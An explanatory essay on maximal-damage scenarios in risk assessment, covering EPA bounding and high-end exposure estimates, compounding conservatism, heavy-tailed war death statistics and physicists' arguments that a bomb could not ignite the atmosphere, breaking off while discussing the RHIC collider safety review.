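# Maximal-damage scenarios: how they bound catastrophic risk, and what goes wrong when they are read as forecasts

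## What a maximal-damage calculation is and what it is used for

A maximal-damage scenario describes how bad an event would be if every uncertain step in it went as badly as it could. Regulators, engineers, emergency planners and campaigners work out such scenarios for hazards ranging from a leaking chemical drum to a nuclear war. The calculation gives an upper limit on the harm, which can be far higher than the expected harm and is of little help in estimating it.

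In 1980, Levenson and Rahn of the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American electric utilities, published *Realistic Estimates of the Consequences of Nuclear Accidents*. They pointed out that a swimming pool holds enough water to drown about 100,000 people by filling their lungs, and that nobody takes this as a measure of how dangerous pools are. They added that the air in a small office could kill more than 500,000 people if injected into their veins 50 cubic centimetres at a time.

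The office figure is correct, since half a million doses of 50 cubic centimetres come to 25 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a small room. But both sums divide a stock of something harmful by the amount that kills one person. This assumes perfect delivery, with every lungful of water reaching a different person, which no ordinary process achieves. Levenson and Rahn thought the same was true of the radioactive material in a reactor core, a claim that depends on the evidence about reactors. Their general point does not rely on that claim. To estimate the danger a lethal stock poses, an analyst needs a mechanism for delivering it and some idea of how often that mechanism operates.

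### Ceilings, high-end estimates and central estimates

People use "worst case" for several different numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which assesses people's exposure to chemicals, ran into this problem when it tried to compare risks across its own programmes. In a memorandum that the National Academies reprinted, the agency recalled that many people saw no difference between a one-in-a-million risk to an "average" individual and the same risk to the "most exposed individual". A town where the most exposed resident has a one-in-a-million risk is much safer than a town where the average resident does, because nearly everybody in the first town has a smaller risk.

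EPA responded with a fixed vocabulary, which is useful well outside chemical regulation. In EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), one of the basic equations gives a person's average daily dose of a chemical over a lifetime:

dose = (concentration × intake rate × duration of exposure) ÷ (body weight × lifetime)

Most of these quantities differ from person to person, and an assessor seldom knows any of them exactly. One option is to set each to its limit, using the highest concentration, the highest intake rate, the lowest body weight, and so on. EPA calls the result a theoretical upper bounding estimate. It is a maximal-damage scenario for one person and one chemical. More broadly, a bounding estimate is any figure higher than the exposure, dose or risk of the most exposed person in the population. An assessor can produce one without setting every term to its limit, as long as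 the result is clearly too high.

A high-end estimate, by contrast, is a plausible figure for actual people near the top of the exposure range, above roughly the 90th percentile but no higher than the most exposed person. To build one from limited data, an assessor sets one or a few of the most influential quantities at or near their maximum and leaves the others at their averages.

| Term | Where it lies among the people exposed |
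|---|---|
| Central estimate | At the mean or the median |
| Reasonable worst case | Between about the 90th and the 98th percentile |
| High-end estimate | Above about the 90th percentile, no higher than the most exposed person |
| Worst case | Usually somewhat above the most exposed person, occasionally level with that person |
| Bounding estimate | Above everyone |

Even the central estimate needs to be labeled as a mean or a median, because a few heavily exposed people can raise the mean far above the median. EPA notes that the mean is often at the 75th percentile or higher.

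In guidance drafted shortly before its 1992 guidelines, EPA told its assessors not to call a bounding estimate or a worst-case scenario a high-end estimate, because a high-end estimate describes a real person and a bounding estimate may not. The extremes that go into a bounding estimate tend not to occur together. For example, the same guidance warns assessors who are building a high-end estimate not to pair a low body weight with a high intake rate, an inconsistent combination that the theoretical upper bound includes. People also react to danger. In the 1992 guidelines, EPA gives the example of someone painting rooms at home, who may breathe less or stop early if the fumes become thick enough, so the highest concentration and the longest exposure do not occur together.

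EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) revised the earlier guidelines but kept the distinction. It defines a bounding estimate as one that exceeds the highest "anticipated" exposure, which makes explicit that the ceiling depends on what the assessor anticipated. EPA also later described the 1992 text as a move away from assuming worst cases and hypothetical maximums. Better measurements and probabilistic models had made it possible to describe the whole range of exposures.

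EPA's percentiles rank people, but a one-off catastrophe has no population of cases to rank, so a percentile has to refer to the range of possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Emergency planners also use "reasonable worst case" more loosely, to mean the worst outcome they judge credible enough to prepare for. In both senses, a reasonable worst case is milder than the maximal-damage scenario, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

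### Bounds on damage and bounds on probability

An estimate is a judgement of what a quantity is, while an upper bound is a value that the quantity cannot exceed if certain assumptions hold. A bound can be correct even when it is a thousand times the true value. There are two kinds of bound, which are easy to confuse.

A commuter who leaves home with 50 dollars in cash and nothing else worth stealing can lose at most 50 dollars to a pickpocket. This limit is a damage bound, and it holds however common theft is at the commuter's station. If 100,000 passengers use the station in a day and the police record every theft there, 20 of all kinds, then the chance that a randomly chosen passenger had a pocket picked that day is at most one in 5,000. This is a probability bound, which applies however much the victims lost.

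A maximal-damage scenario limits how much damage an event could do, but the event could still happen once a year or once in the life of the universe. An argument that an event is very unlikely doesn't limit how bad it would be, so neither bound can replace the other. Both bounds also depend on assumptions that readers may not see. For example, the one in 5,000 figure no longer holds if half the victims never report the theft.

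### Four uses

The uses of a ceiling differ in what they ask of the number, and a figure that serves one may mislead in another.

Screening is the least demanding use of a maximal-damage calculation. An assessor at a contaminated site may have to consider many routes by which a chemical could reach people, such as drinking water, dust, fish and skin contact. Studying them all in detail would waste effort, so the assessor makes conservative assumptions, which err towards overstating the danger (for instance, that a resident stays at home 24 hours a day), and compares the resulting dose with a level of concern agreed in advance. If even this inflated dose is trivial, and would remain trivial when added to the doses from other routes, the assessor drops the route from the study. The estimate must be higher than the true dose, but how much higher doesn't matter as long as it is still below the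 level of concern.

If a bounding estimate does not eliminate an exposure pathway, the assessor has learned almost nothing. EPA states plainly that such an estimate can eliminate a pathway but cannot show that a pathway matters or serve as an estimate of anyone's actual exposure. The assessor then has to get better data, a step people skip when they treat an alarming upper bound as a finding.

Setting a design limit is more demanding because overstating the load costs money. A lift manufacturer sizes the cable for a full car plus a margin, although most trips carry two or three people, but any strength added for a load that can never occur is wasted. The designer therefore needs a ceiling over a stated range of conditions and must decide which conditions to leave out. That decision depends on how much harm a failure would do. EPA's glossary acknowledges that worst-case scenarios are useful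 where an unlikely event could bring a catastrophe "that must be avoided even at great cost". For sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, EPA uses a figure below the maximum, the highest exposure that assessors can reasonably expect at the site. This is well above the average but still within the range of possible exposures.

Planners have to prepare before they know which event is coming. To help them, the US National Hurricane Center produces the *Storm Surge Maximum of the Maximum (MOM)* maps, which show how high the sea could rise along a stretch of coast in a hurricane of a given category under "perfect" storm conditions. To make them, the Center simulates many storms with different speeds, tracks and landfalls, then takes the highest water level that any of them produced in each small square of the map. Each stretch of coast has ten maps, one for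 each combination of five storm categories and two tide levels.

The squares on one map may thus show flooding from different storms, and the user cannot tell which. The National Hurricane Center states that no single hurricane will produce the regional flooding that a map shows. The maps still work for drawing evacuation zones, their intended use, because each neighbourhood needs to know whether water could reach it in a storm of that category. But adding up all the flooded houses on a map would overstate the toll of any single storm. A planner who has to decide how many boats or shelter beds the whole region needs at once should start from a single severe but possible storm.

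Warning is the most demanding use, because people have to act on a warning for a particular event, often at some cost. According to the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies (AMWA), the Hurricane Center announced before the 2016 season that it would issue a different map for approaching storms, after several years of consultation with emergency managers, broadcast meteorologists and social scientists. This map shows the water heights that people should prepare for given the uncertainty in the forecast, a reasonable worst case that the Center puts at a 10 percent chance. Unlike the maximal maps, a map of this sort comes with an exceedance probability, the chance that the damage will be greater than a given amount.

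Such a map has to cover a lot of forecast uncertainty. The *Storm Surge Product Decision Support Wedge*, an older guide to these products, puts the average error in a storm's predicted position 48 hours before landfall at nearly 100 nautical miles. Combined with the usual error in wind speed, it says, that could be the difference between a Category One hurricane at Pensacola and a Category Three at New Orleans. The guide advises against relying on any one product in those hours.

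The split between planning maps and warning maps also fits a point that Levenson and Rahn made about nuclear emergencies. Evacuation is itself dangerous and expensive, so they argued that an estimate of harm used to order one must match what is actually likely, and that officials should assess the risks of moving people on the same basis as the risks of the accident. If officials assume the worst about the accident but average conditions for the evacuation, they will order people out too often. An upper bound is enough for a planning map, because drawing a zone years ahead costs little.

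### Two errors

One error is to read a ceiling as a forecast. The error is easy to miss because both are usually given in the same units. Suppose an assessor finds that a pollutant's cancer risk is at most one in 100,000 and that ten million people breathe it. Multiplying gives 100 cases. That is the most the assumptions allow, and the real number could be far lower, but it is easily read as a prediction. EPA warns its assessors that a figure calculated this way expresses a hypothetical risk in an understandable form and should not be confused with an actuarial prediction, which is based on a great deal of data about actual cases.

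The opposite error, trusting an upper bound that is too low, gets less attention and can do more damage. EPA's theoretical upper bound is certain to exceed every real exposure only if the assessor knows the true limits of the quantities that go into it. If the assessor takes the highest concentration from ten soil samples, the highest in the field may be higher still. The assessor can also miss whole routes of exposure. EPA gives the example of soil contaminated with PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. An assessor who considers only skin contact may overlook the dust that people inhale and the fish that they catch in a stream below the site. The total can then still be too low, however pessimistic the assumptions about skin contact are.

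Guarding against one error can lead to the other. An analyst who trims the assumptions to make a scenario more believable may set the ceiling below the damage that could actually occur and still call it the "worst case". Levenson and Rahn saw the first error clearly, but they set a ceiling of their own when they wrote that a public catastrophe from a reactor accident "will not occur". That ceiling holds only if no accident can supply the missing means of dispersal.

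Even the swimming pool figure of 100,000 deaths is not a strict upper limit, because it assumes that each death takes a full lungful of water, and people drown after inhaling far less.

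## What an upper bound does and does not imply

When screening hazards, an analyst can drop one whose upper bound on damage is tolerable, but can infer almost nothing about the likely harm from an intolerable upper bound.

Let D be the damage, Dmax the ceiling on it, and T the most damage that the people concerned would tolerate. If Dmax ≤ T, then D ≤ T. If Dmax > T, D may or may not exceed T.

A high upper bound is a reason to keep studying a hazard, and it gives the analyst a list of assumptions to check, starting with those that affect the result most. EPA's 2019 guidelines likewise put screening first, followed by a sensitivity analysis to find the most influential inputs. But a change in the upper bound is poor evidence of a change in the danger. Suppose an engineer has calculated the most ammonia that a failed valve could release, then learns that the pipe behind the valve holds twice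 as much as the drawings showed. The upper bound doubles, but the likely release may stay the same because most leaks drain only a little of the pipe.

Some critics of cautious risk figures make the reverse mistake and treat a high upper bound as a sign that the true risk is low. A 1991 article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, asserted that the true risk is just as likely to be as small as the lower bound, which may be zero. An upper bound doesn't support that claim. The risk analyst Adam Finkel had already objected to a similar one in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), pointing out that the best estimate from an animal experiment is often above zero. In those cases, anyone who believes the chemical is harmless has to assume that the tumours in the treated animals were due to chance.

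Even a tolerable upper bound applies only to the quantity the analyst calculated. A bound on the damage from one event limits the damage in a year only if something also limits the number of events. No single car crash can kill more than a few dozen people, but road travel is still a major hazard because there are so many crashes.

### A bound on the expected damage

A ceiling becomes more useful once the analyst knows something about probability. Pick a level of damage d, well below the ceiling, and let q be the chance that the damage exceeds d. With probability 1 − q the damage is d or less, so these milder outcomes add at most (1 − q)d to the average. With probability q the damage is more than d but still no more than Dmax, so the severe outcomes add at most q·Dmax. Together they give a bound on the expected damage E[D], the average over all outcomes weighted by their probability:

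E[D] ≤ (1 − q)d + q·Dmax

If a type of accident can kill at most 1,000,000 people (Dmax) and has a 0.001 chance (q) of killing more than 100 (d), the milder accidents add at most 99.9 deaths to the expected toll and the severe ones at most 1,000. The expected toll is therefore at most about 1,100 deaths per accident.

The true average reaches this bound only if every accident kills either exactly 100 people or exactly a million. At the other extreme, if one accident in 1,000 kills just over 100 people and the rest kill no one, the average is a little over 0.1 deaths. The expected toll could therefore be anywhere between about 0.1 and 1,100.

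Changing q while leaving the ceiling alone shows how much depends on it:

| Chance of more than 100 deaths (q) | Bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,090 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 |

The bound varies almost a thousandfold across the rows, even though the ceiling is always a million deaths. Nearly all of the bound comes from the severe accidents when q is well above 1 in 10,000, but most of it comes from the milder ones when q is well below that, so reducing q further hardly changes the result. An analyst who knows nothing about q has to allow for q = 1, where the bound equals the ceiling.

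If the exact value of q is unknown, an upper limit on it is enough, because the right-hand side rises with q. But the limit has to be credible and, when Dmax is everyone alive, extremely small. That is why the physicist Adrian Kent proposed a test for such limits, and why the chance of an error in the argument behind q can matter more than q itself.

### Compounding conservatism

Analysts usually calculate an upper bound on a complicated hazard by multiplying several quantities, so a little caution in estimating each one can greatly inflate the result. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) gave a simple example in *The Perils of Prudence*. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor sets each to twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

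Assessors more often set a factor at a high percentile, and then the overstatement depends on how much the factors vary. Suppose five independent factors are each lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal bell curve, and that each natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Risk analysts often use the lognormal distribution when an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so each factor's 95th percentile is e^1.645, or about 5.2, times its median. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives about 3,700 times the median of the product.

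An assessor who multiplies the 95th percentiles of five independent factors gets a figure far above the 95th percentile of their product, because the factors are seldom all high at once. When factors multiply, their logarithms add. The sum of five independent, normally distributed logarithms, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The 95th percentile of the product is therefore e^(1.645 × 2.24) times the median, or about 40 times. The assessor's figure is about 94 times higher than that, and the product exceeds it only about once in 8,500 cases.

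Critics of cautious assessments sometimes claimed an even greater overstatement. They reasoned that if each of five estimates has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel called this close to sleight of hand. The calculation counts only the cases in which all five estimates are too low, but one very low estimate can outweigh four high ones. He calculated that multiplying the 95th percentiles of three lognormal factors gives the 99.8th percentile of their product, so the chance of an underestimate is about 1 in 500. He compared this with the critics' 1 in 3 million, but that figure is for five factors. Their method gives 1 in 8,000 for three factors, which is still far too small.

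All of this assumes that the factors are independent. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the standard deviation of the sum is 5 instead of √5, and the product of the five 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product. The overstatement disappears. Partial correlation removes much of it:

| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | Chance that the product exceeds the assessor's figure | Assessor's figure as a multiple of the true 95th percentile |
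|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8,500 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 330 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 59 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 |

Errors in real assessments can be correlated. In Finkel's example, an assessor who overlooks an indirect route by which a chemical reaches people may underestimate both the average concentration and the number of people exposed.

Correlation has an even larger effect on the mean. The assessor's figure is about 300 times the mean of the product if the factors are independent, but only about one-seventieth of it if they are perfectly correlated, because a few very large values then dominate the average. Anyone who calls an estimate "conservative" because each input is at its 95th percentile is therefore assuming something about how the inputs are related.

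### The dispute over conservative regulation

In the 1980s and 1990s, American risk analysts argued over whether regulators should give up conservative assumptions, especially about chemicals that might cause cancer. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, senior EPA officials usually saw a "plausible upper bound" on a chemical's risk but rarely the range or the most likely value. Assessors reached that bound through a long series of cautious choices. They might assume that factories ran at full capacity and that somebody lived outdoors at the most polluted spot for a lifetime. They used results from the most sensitive animals and converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold when the animals were mice. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, a group of decision analysts tried two values for each of three factors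 and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that upper-bound estimates overstate some risks by a larger factor than others, which can lead regulators to rank hazards incorrectly. If the factor were the same for every hazard, the ranking would still be correct. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the figures will control the less dangerous chemical first.

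In 1985, EPA decided to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Opponents said the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate extrapolated from workers who had breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, and applied the result to the whole population. The estimate for lead and heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were for that group. Lead still came out as much the greater danger. The rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease, while the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancer cases a year. If the two hazards had been closer in size, comparing an inflated estimate with a partial one could have reversed the decision.

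EPA had decided that after a clean-up under Superfund, the hazardous waste programme, no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that the agency's instructions for calculating exposure combined cautious assumptions and so led to clean-ups far stricter than that policy required.

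Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, reports one of Burmaster and Harris's comparisons. New Jersey's environmental agency had assessed the cancer risk to people swallowing soil that contained chloroform. It used upper-bound values for three factors and calculated a risk of 8.3 in a million. Burmaster and Harris compared this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its distribution and calculates the risk. The agency's figure was almost nine times the 95th percentile of the simulated risks, which was 0.95 in a million. The lognormal arithmetic above gives a similar overstatement, about eightfold, for three independent factors with a log standard deviation of 1.

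Results from other sites differed. Poulter notes that when Roy Smith ran the same kind of comparison at a Superfund site in 1994, EPA's standard method gave figures close to the simulated 95th percentile. She also cautions that simple simulations usually treat the inputs as independent. If input values that raise exposure tend to occur together, such a simulation will underestimate the 95th percentile and make the official figure look more cautious than it is.

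In *Retrospective on U.S. Health Risk Assessment* (1995), Paustenbach, a toxicologist at an environmental engineering firm, wrote that U.S. regulators had built their assessments to overestimate risk, and advised other countries not to use worst-case assumptions repeatedly.

Finkel accepted that some assumptions were gratuitous, but doubted that the final figures were generally too high. His strongest argument was that assessors left out sources of risk. Standard assessments treated everybody as equally susceptible to carcinogens, but his preliminary work suggested that 5 percent of people might be about 25 times more susceptible than average. Many assessments also ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower.

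Some supposedly cautious steps understated risk. One was to assume a straight line between dose and risk, which experts widely regarded as the most pessimistic plausible model. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a straight line fitted to high-dose animal results made the chemical look one-ninth as potent as a line fitted to low-dose results did. The enzymes that turn vinyl chloride into its harmful form become saturated at high doses, so high-dose tests understate its effect at low doses.

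Finkel also defended the upper confidence limits that EPA used when it fitted curves to animal data. He reworked an example of Paustenbach's in which two laboratories run the same experiment and their results differ by a single tumour. The best estimates of the risk at a low dose differ 174-fold, while the upper limits differ by only 25 percent. A regulator who switched to best estimates would get lower numbers that depend much more on chance.

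An estimate that is 95 percent certain to be high enough can still be well below the average of the possibilities. Finkel's article *Has risk assessment become too conservative?* cited a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but a randomly chosen home had only about a 20 percent chance of exceeding it, so an estimate equal to the average would have looked too pessimistic for four homes in five. The effect is stronger when the uncertainty is wider. If three independent lognormal factors are each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, the mean of their product is about four times its 95th percentile.

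A direct test would compare cancer risks estimated from animal studies with cancer rates in people. In 1989 Finkel could cite only one thorough attempt, by Allen, Crump and Shipp, which covered 23 substances. The animal-based estimates agreed fairly well with the human figures on average, but some were far too high and others far too low. As Finkel acknowledged, critics could reply that the comparison left out every chemical that causes cancer in rodents but has no known effect on people. This gap is serious because the standard method would exaggerate the risks of those chemicals most.

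Finkel agreed with Nichols and Zeckhauser on more than their rhetoric suggests. He conceded that "some worst cases are simply 'worse' than others" and that this distorts comparisons between hazards, though he thought best estimates would misrank hazards too. All three wanted assessors to report a range of possible risks with a probability for each.

Nichols and Zeckhauser disagreed with Finkel about what officials should do with the range. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted them to use the expected value. In their example, chemical A carries a cancer risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, while chemical B has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's upper bound is ten times worse, but a person exposed to B has a 1 in 20,000 chance of cancer, half the chance from A. Finkel replied that half a chance of a loaf of bread is not the same as half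 a loaf, and that the weights given to rival theories would often be guesses. Nichols and Zeckhauser are right about one person choosing between A and B, because that person either gets cancer or doesn't, so only the overall chance matters. But the choice depends on the 5 percent estimate, and Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that for some of the most important steps in cancer assessment, such probabilities could only come from expert opinion.

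### When the maximum drives the mean

In most of these cases, an analyst estimating expected harm can largely ignore the theoretical maximum. The exception is when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are rare but still common enough to affect the average.

A historian who studied only typical wars, for example, would badly underestimate the average number of battle deaths per war. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the median in the standard dataset of 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 is 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused 16.6 million. Averaged over all 95 wars, the deaths from the Second World War alone come to about 175,000 per war, 22 times the median.

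Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. To compare wars across 2,000 years, they scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015. They fitted a curve to the conflicts with scaled tolls above 145,000. Far out on that curve, a war ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more than twice as much to the average as the one before it, and if death tolls had no upper limit, the average would be infinite. In their model, the mean is finite only if the shape parameter ξ is below 1, and they estimated ξ at about 1.59.

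But the steps can't go on forever, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb used the 2015 world population, 7.2 billion, as the ceiling. The usual statistical tools for such heavy tails assume that there is no ceiling, so they first stretched the scale. With H as the ceiling and L as the lower threshold of 145,000, they replaced each toll y with

z = L − H·log((H − y)/(H − L))

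The stretching barely changes the tolls of the wars in the record. For example, 100 million deaths becomes 100.7 million. The effect is much larger near the ceiling, where 3.6 billion becomes about 5 billion, 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion, and the whole world population becomes infinity. They fitted the curve to the stretched values, where an unlimited tail is valid, and converted the result back to real deaths.

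The published estimate of the mean is 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the simple average of 17.7 million for recorded conflicts. The published formula and parameters give about 30 million, still well above the simple average. The simple average is too low because the record is too short to contain the rarest and largest wars in proportion to their effect on the mean. The ratio of the estimated mean to the simple average ranges from 1.85 for conflicts above a million deaths to 2.88 for those above 50,000. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), puts the true mean at three or more times the simple average.

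Without the ceiling, the mean would not be finite, but the ceiling's exact value matters less. When Cirillo and Taleb raised it by 25 percent, from 7.2 to 9 billion, the mean rose by less than 10 percent, to 40.4 million.

How much a ceiling affects the mean death toll depends on the tail of the distribution, or how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier. Suppose a hazard always kills at least 1,000 people, and we count any toll above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling. If an event ten times as deadly is 100 times as rare, raising the ceiling from a million to a billion raises the mean from 1,999 deaths to 2,000. If it is only about four times as rare, as in the war data, the same change raises the mean from about 33,000 to about 447,000. An analyst can ignore the ceiling in the first case, but in the second, an error in the ceiling would distort the estimated mean. The economist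 Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate policy on tails of the second kind.

The 36.9 million is a rough figure. The deadliest conflict in the record relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed an estimated 19 percent of humanity, so the curve between 19 and 100 percent is extrapolated, and with the fitted parameters that range contributes about 60 percent of the mean. The old death tolls are also uncertain. For the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, the estimates in the dataset run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of unreliable records by removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the tail stayed heavy enough to imply an infinite mean in more than 99 percent of the trials. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few doubtful records, but it can't show that the curve keeps its shape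 beyond the recorded conflicts. In a subsection of the review *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo describes the mean and the other averages as finite but hard to estimate.

The choice of curve is also open to challenge. Cirillo and Taleb applied similar methods to deaths in epidemics, and *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) proposed a truncated lognormal distribution as an alternative. A lognormal tail is heavy too, but it eventually falls fast enough for the mean to be finite even without a ceiling.

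## Physical calculations meant to rule a catastrophe out

An upper limit on the damage is not reassuring if an accident could kill everyone. Reassurance then requires an argument that the accident can't happen or is extremely unlikely. Physicists have made such arguments about the first atomic bombs and about particle colliders. For the bomb, they compared rates of energy gain and loss and did not calculate a probability. For the colliders, they calculated upper bounds on the probability. These bounds seemed tiny, but less so after a critic multiplied them by the world's population to get the expected number of deaths.

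### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb heated the air enough to fuse some of them, the energy they released might fuse more nuclei nearby, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became scientific director of the bomb project, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

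Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the case for going ahead with the first test, Trinity, in July 1945 rested on theory. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out that theory in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. They adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. Fusion could spread through the air only if newly heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it, so they calculated both rates.

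To calculate the energy gains, they took the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous reaction. They assumed that every fusion produced a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although some possible outcomes release less. One outcome releases more, but it is rare, and its energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not keep the burning going.

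They also assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. This gives each nucleus an effective target area, or cross section, of about 2 barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation, they used this value even for slow nuclei, although electric repulsion keeps nearly all slow nuclei apart. In the other, they reduced it at low energies, using the physicist George Gamow's formula for the chance that two nuclei get through the repulsion.

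Hot nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, and an electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rate of loss by finding, for each temperature of the nuclei, the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It was above 1 at every temperature, so any burning would die out. It was in the thousands at low temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

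The factor of 1.6 understates the safety margin because it compares an exaggerated gain with a realistic loss. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so if nitrogen nuclei fuse half as often as LA-602 assumes, the factor doubles. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s, without being told what the data were for, and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. The required temperature was also far out of reach, since a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

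The bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air. The helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy, so most of that energy would escape from a much smaller fireball. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV takes about as much energy as splitting every atom in 1,000 tonnes of plutonium. The Trinity bomb split about a kilogram. In a still larger fireball, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy, and this loss would stop the burning within a few hundred metres.

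In their abstract, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air impossible, but in their conclusion they allowed a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The safety factor shows only that the burning would not spread, and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination.

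The question came back in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb might ignite the air and the oceans. The director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory responded in a letter to the government, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff had repeated the calculation with more pessimistic assumptions: a cross section five times larger than the touching distance implies and a 375-megaton bomb. In the air, the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses comparatively easily, and the water added 0.006 percent.

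Batzel also gave a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the reaction rate. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, and the air then came into balance with its own radiation, its temperature would be below 0.0015 MeV. That is thousands of times lower than the temperature at which the safety factor falls to 1.6.

In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to ignite a planet. They found that an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium as the real one could burn if a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited it. The largest bomb anyone has exploded released about 50 megatons.

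### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations had put it at "slightly less".

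Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive Compton's probability of atmospheric ignition. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had already written in the *Bulletin*, in reply to Dudley, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

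Bethe also believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say what she reported, because he never corrected her. In the 1991 interview Bethe explained it differently, saying that Compton had never seen the calculations and so went on worrying. Horgan's retelling gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

Bethe seems to have been right that the air either can sustain the reaction or can't. But anyone deciding in 1945 whether to test the bomb also had to consider the probability that the theorists had missed something. LA-602 contains no estimate of that probability. If Compton meant what Buck reported, he was prepared to accept a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, given a world population of about 2.3 billion.

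### The Moon and the collider

Later physicists could draw on natural events, a source of evidence that Teller's group barely used. If a process has already occurred many times in nature without disaster, repeating it a few more times can't be very dangerous. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983, when they considered whether a collider could tip empty space into a more stable state and destroy everything in it. They showed that natural collisions were much more likely to have done this already than any foreseeable machine would be to do it.

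The argument faced its hardest test in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After some public alarm, the laboratory asked a panel of physicists to assess possible disasters. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 1999), the panel quickly dismissed black holes because the quantities that govern their production were "absurdly small".

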